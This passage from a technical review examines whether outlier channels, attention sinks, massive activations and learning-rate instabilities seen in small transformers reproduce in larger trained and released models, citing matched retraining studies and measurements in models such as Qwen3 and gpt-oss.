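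He and colleagues also trained a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, of the kind the 2023 study lacks. The standard model reached an average kurtosis of more than 600. The Outlier Protected model, which has no ordinary normalization layers, stayed below 10 and matched the standard model's loss. Most of the settings had been tuned for the standard model, so poor tuning of the baseline doesn't explain the match. But the models trained on only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, and the Outlier Protected model might have fallen behind with more training. At 1.2 billion parameters, the losses of the same two designs stayed close over 90 billion tokens.

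Two results suggest that a recipe's effects do not carry over easily between model sizes. Removing dropout from the 125-million-parameter model raised its kurtosis from 25.6 to 46.7, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues found that rounding did more damage to models with more dropout. The studies differ in much besides size, and the effects in the larger models are small, so this may not be a true reversal.

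The other result concerns ε, a small constant in the Adam optimizer. Adam divides the running average of a weight's gradient by √v + ε, where √v is the typical size of that gradient. At 125 million parameters, raising ε from 10^−8 to 10^−5 reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 15.19. At 7 billion parameters, it again suppressed outliers but made training significantly slower, a drawback that a researcher testing only the small models would have missed.

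Smaller gradients in larger models could explain the slowdown. The constant ε multiplies each step by √v / (√v + ε), where √v is the typical gradient size. With ε at 10^−5, the step keeps 91 per cent of its size when the typical gradient is 10^−4, but only 9 per cent when it is 10^−6. A Google DeepMind study of training instability found that gradients shrink as models grow.

Sinks also form in small models, where some of their features change with size. In Wang's experiments, the benefit of an empty softmax slot shrank as models grew from 10 to 124 million parameters, even though the slot absorbed more attention. Wang suggests that larger baselines are better at imitating the slot with an ordinary sink. Gates began to filter out irrelevant content somewhere between 10 and 50 million parameters, so an experiment at 10 million would have missed that benefit.

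Small experiments don't always reproduce the effect that a gate has in larger models. In Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, a gate removed nearly all the attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) tested a gate in a pilot with inputs of up to 768 tokens. The largest activation fell from 74.9 to 36.2, but attention to sinks fell by 17 per cent, which was within the variation between seeds. Small size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a gate reduced both sinks and massive activations in a model with 410 million parameters.

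### Instability at high learning rates

Some failures of large models seem not to occur in small ones trained with the same settings. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) shows that a higher learning rate can cause them in small models too.

Training of an image model with 22 billion parameters broke down when its attention scores grew until each token attended to only one other token. The usual remedy is to normalize queries and keys before comparing them. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the failure in much smaller language models by raising the learning rate, and the same remedy worked. Normalization allowed a model with 1.2 billion parameters to train successfully even at a learning rate of 0.3. Without it, larger models failed at lower learning rates, so a rate that works for a small model can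 cause training to fail in a larger one.

In the other failure, the scores y(i) that a model gives to each possible next token all drift far below zero. This can happen because the softmax divides each exp(y(i)) by the sum of these exponentials, Z, so adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Developers of large models had prevented this with a small penalty, 0.0001 · (ln Z)². The drift also occurred in a model with 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1, and the same penalty fixed it.

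Wortsman and colleagues summarize how fragile a recipe is by its learning-rate sensitivity. They train at seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and average

min(final loss, initial loss) − best loss

over the seven runs. Suppose that the initial loss is 10.4 nats, five runs reach 3.0 and two diverge. The sensitivity is then 2 × 7.4 / 7, or about 2.1 nats. A model that reached 3.0 at every rate would have a sensitivity of zero. Sensitivity rose with model size even when they normalized queries and keys, and it rose faster when they added layers than when they widened them.

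Extrapolating from smaller models can also predict failures. Wortsman and colleagues used this method to forecast that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01, and a test run confirmed it.

This suggests that retraining experiments should test the baseline and the variant over a range of learning rates, not only at the best one. HybridNorm broke down at 3 billion parameters, and a sweep at 1.2 billion might have shown that it was stable only over a narrow range of learning rates. In Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter models, plain DynamicTanh had a much lower learning-rate limit than ordinary normalization. Repeating the sweep at two or three sizes would indicate whether that limit falls fast enough with scale to rule out DynamicTanh for large models.

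High learning rates can also cause failures that differ from those of the large model. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) follows the approach of Wortsman and colleagues to study low-precision training in a small network that learns to imitate a fixed one. This network can become unstable even at full precision if the learning rate is too high. The study therefore avoids settings where this happens, so that any remaining failures are more likely to come from the number format.

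A small model's failure is more credible as a reproduction of a large model's failure if it has the same internal warning signs and responds to the same remedy. *MSign* (2026) looks for such signs in a small GPT-style model that fails at an ordinary learning rate. It tracks stable rank, which falls when a few directions come to dominate a weight matrix. In one run, the stable rank of the early layers' weight matrices dropped sharply around step 20,000, just as the gradients began to explode.

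Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence but not sudden loss spikes, so their results provide little evidence about the frequent spikes in Qiu and colleagues' clipped model.

### Structures in released models

Anyone can measure sinks and outliers in a released model whose weights are public. Such measurements reach far larger sizes than retraining experiments, but they are observational, because nobody trained a matching model without the structure. Qiu and colleagues ran the same texts through four released models:

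| Model | Attention | Sinks on real tokens | Massive activations | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Softmax | Yes | Yes, above 1,000 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Softmax | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Gated, partly linear | Weaker | None prominent (largest value 38.5) | Yes |
| gpt-oss | Softmax with learned sinks | No | No | Yes |

A learned sink takes up spare attention, much as Wang's sink logit does, so no real token has to. Sinks and massive activations appear in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, so they are not confined to small or briefly trained models. Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss are evidence that useful large models can work without massive activations. Both still have residual sinks, the kind of outlier that Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022.

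The table cannot reveal which design choice removed what. Qwen3-Next differs from Qwen3-235B in its gates, but it also replaces much of its softmax attention with linear attention, which has no softmax. Qiu and colleagues' matched models with 2 billion parameters separate the two changes:

| Model with 2 billion parameters | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 6,000 | 1.964 |
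| Softmax attention with gates | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| One part softmax to three parts linear | 1,800 | 1.926 |
| The same mixture with gates | 1,100 | 1.921 |

Here the switch to mostly linear attention reduced the largest activation more than the gates did. Someone who compared only the released models could easily credit the gates with the whole reduction.

Sinks and massive activations decline together in both Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss, but Sun and colleagues' experiments showed that they don't have to. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) gives another example, a modified model with a stronger first-token sink than the baseline but much smaller internal vectors.

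Released models can also show that a structure appears regularly across models. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that massive activations arise in a single layer in models of different sizes and families. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where normalization singles out the first token and the feed-forward block then enlarges it. Sun and colleagues traced the extreme values in Qwen3 8B to block 14, which is the feed-forward half of the seventh layer if both studies count from one. This agreement suggests a common cause, but since released models share many training choices, the cause could be size, architecture or optimizer.

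Shi and colleagues also found that weakening the effect of massive activations in trained models improved scores slightly. This is consistent with the harm Dettmers and colleagues caused by zeroing whole channels, because reducing a structure's influence is a much milder change than deleting it.

### The largest matched pairs

"Largest" can mean the most parameters or the most training. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token, so mixture-of-experts models need less compute per token than dense models of the same size.

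| Matched models | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (10^21 operations) | Structure that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 7 billion | 6 billion | 0.25 | Outlier channels |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | 100 billion | 4.2 | Sinks and massive activations |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2026 | 24.6 billion (2.7 active) | 500 billion | 8.1 | Residual sinks |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2026 | 7.4 billion (1.7 active) | 1.2 trillion | 12 | Residual sinks |
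| Gated-attention study, 2025 | 15 billion (fewer active) | 400 billion | Below 36 | Sinks and massive activations |
| Gated-attention study, 2025 | 1.7 billion | 3.5 trillion | 36 | Sinks |

The largest matched retraining here has 24.6 billion parameters. Its baseline already had gated attention, so it tests the removal of residual sinks but not of attention sinks. The largest comparison for attention sinks has 15 billion parameters. The pair with only 1.7 billion parameters used the most compute, because it trained on so much text.

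The two sizes of mixture-of-experts model in the 2026 study also allow a rough check on scale. GatedNorm improved the average benchmark score by 1.38 points at 7.4 billion parameters and by 2.08 at 24.6 billion. PreAffine, which moves outliers into learned factors, produced smaller gains of 1.12 and 0.28 points. But each score comes from a single run, and the smaller models trained on more than twice as much text, so these results don't reliably show how the gains change with scale.

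The stage of training complicates comparisons between model sizes. In the 24.6-billion-parameter baseline, outliers grew quickly at first and then shrank as the learning rate fell. The PreAffine model had a similar surge in the first tenth of training, before its learned factors took over. If outliers are near their peak in one model and another model is near the end of its schedule, the difference may look like an effect of size.

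Qwen3-235B has almost ten times as many parameters as the largest matched pair. Outsiders can't measure sinks and outliers in closed models, because that requires access to attention weights and activations. They also can't check whether a result at 7 or 24.6 billion parameters holds for those models unless developers publish the architecture, the internal measurements and any matched runs behind their choices.
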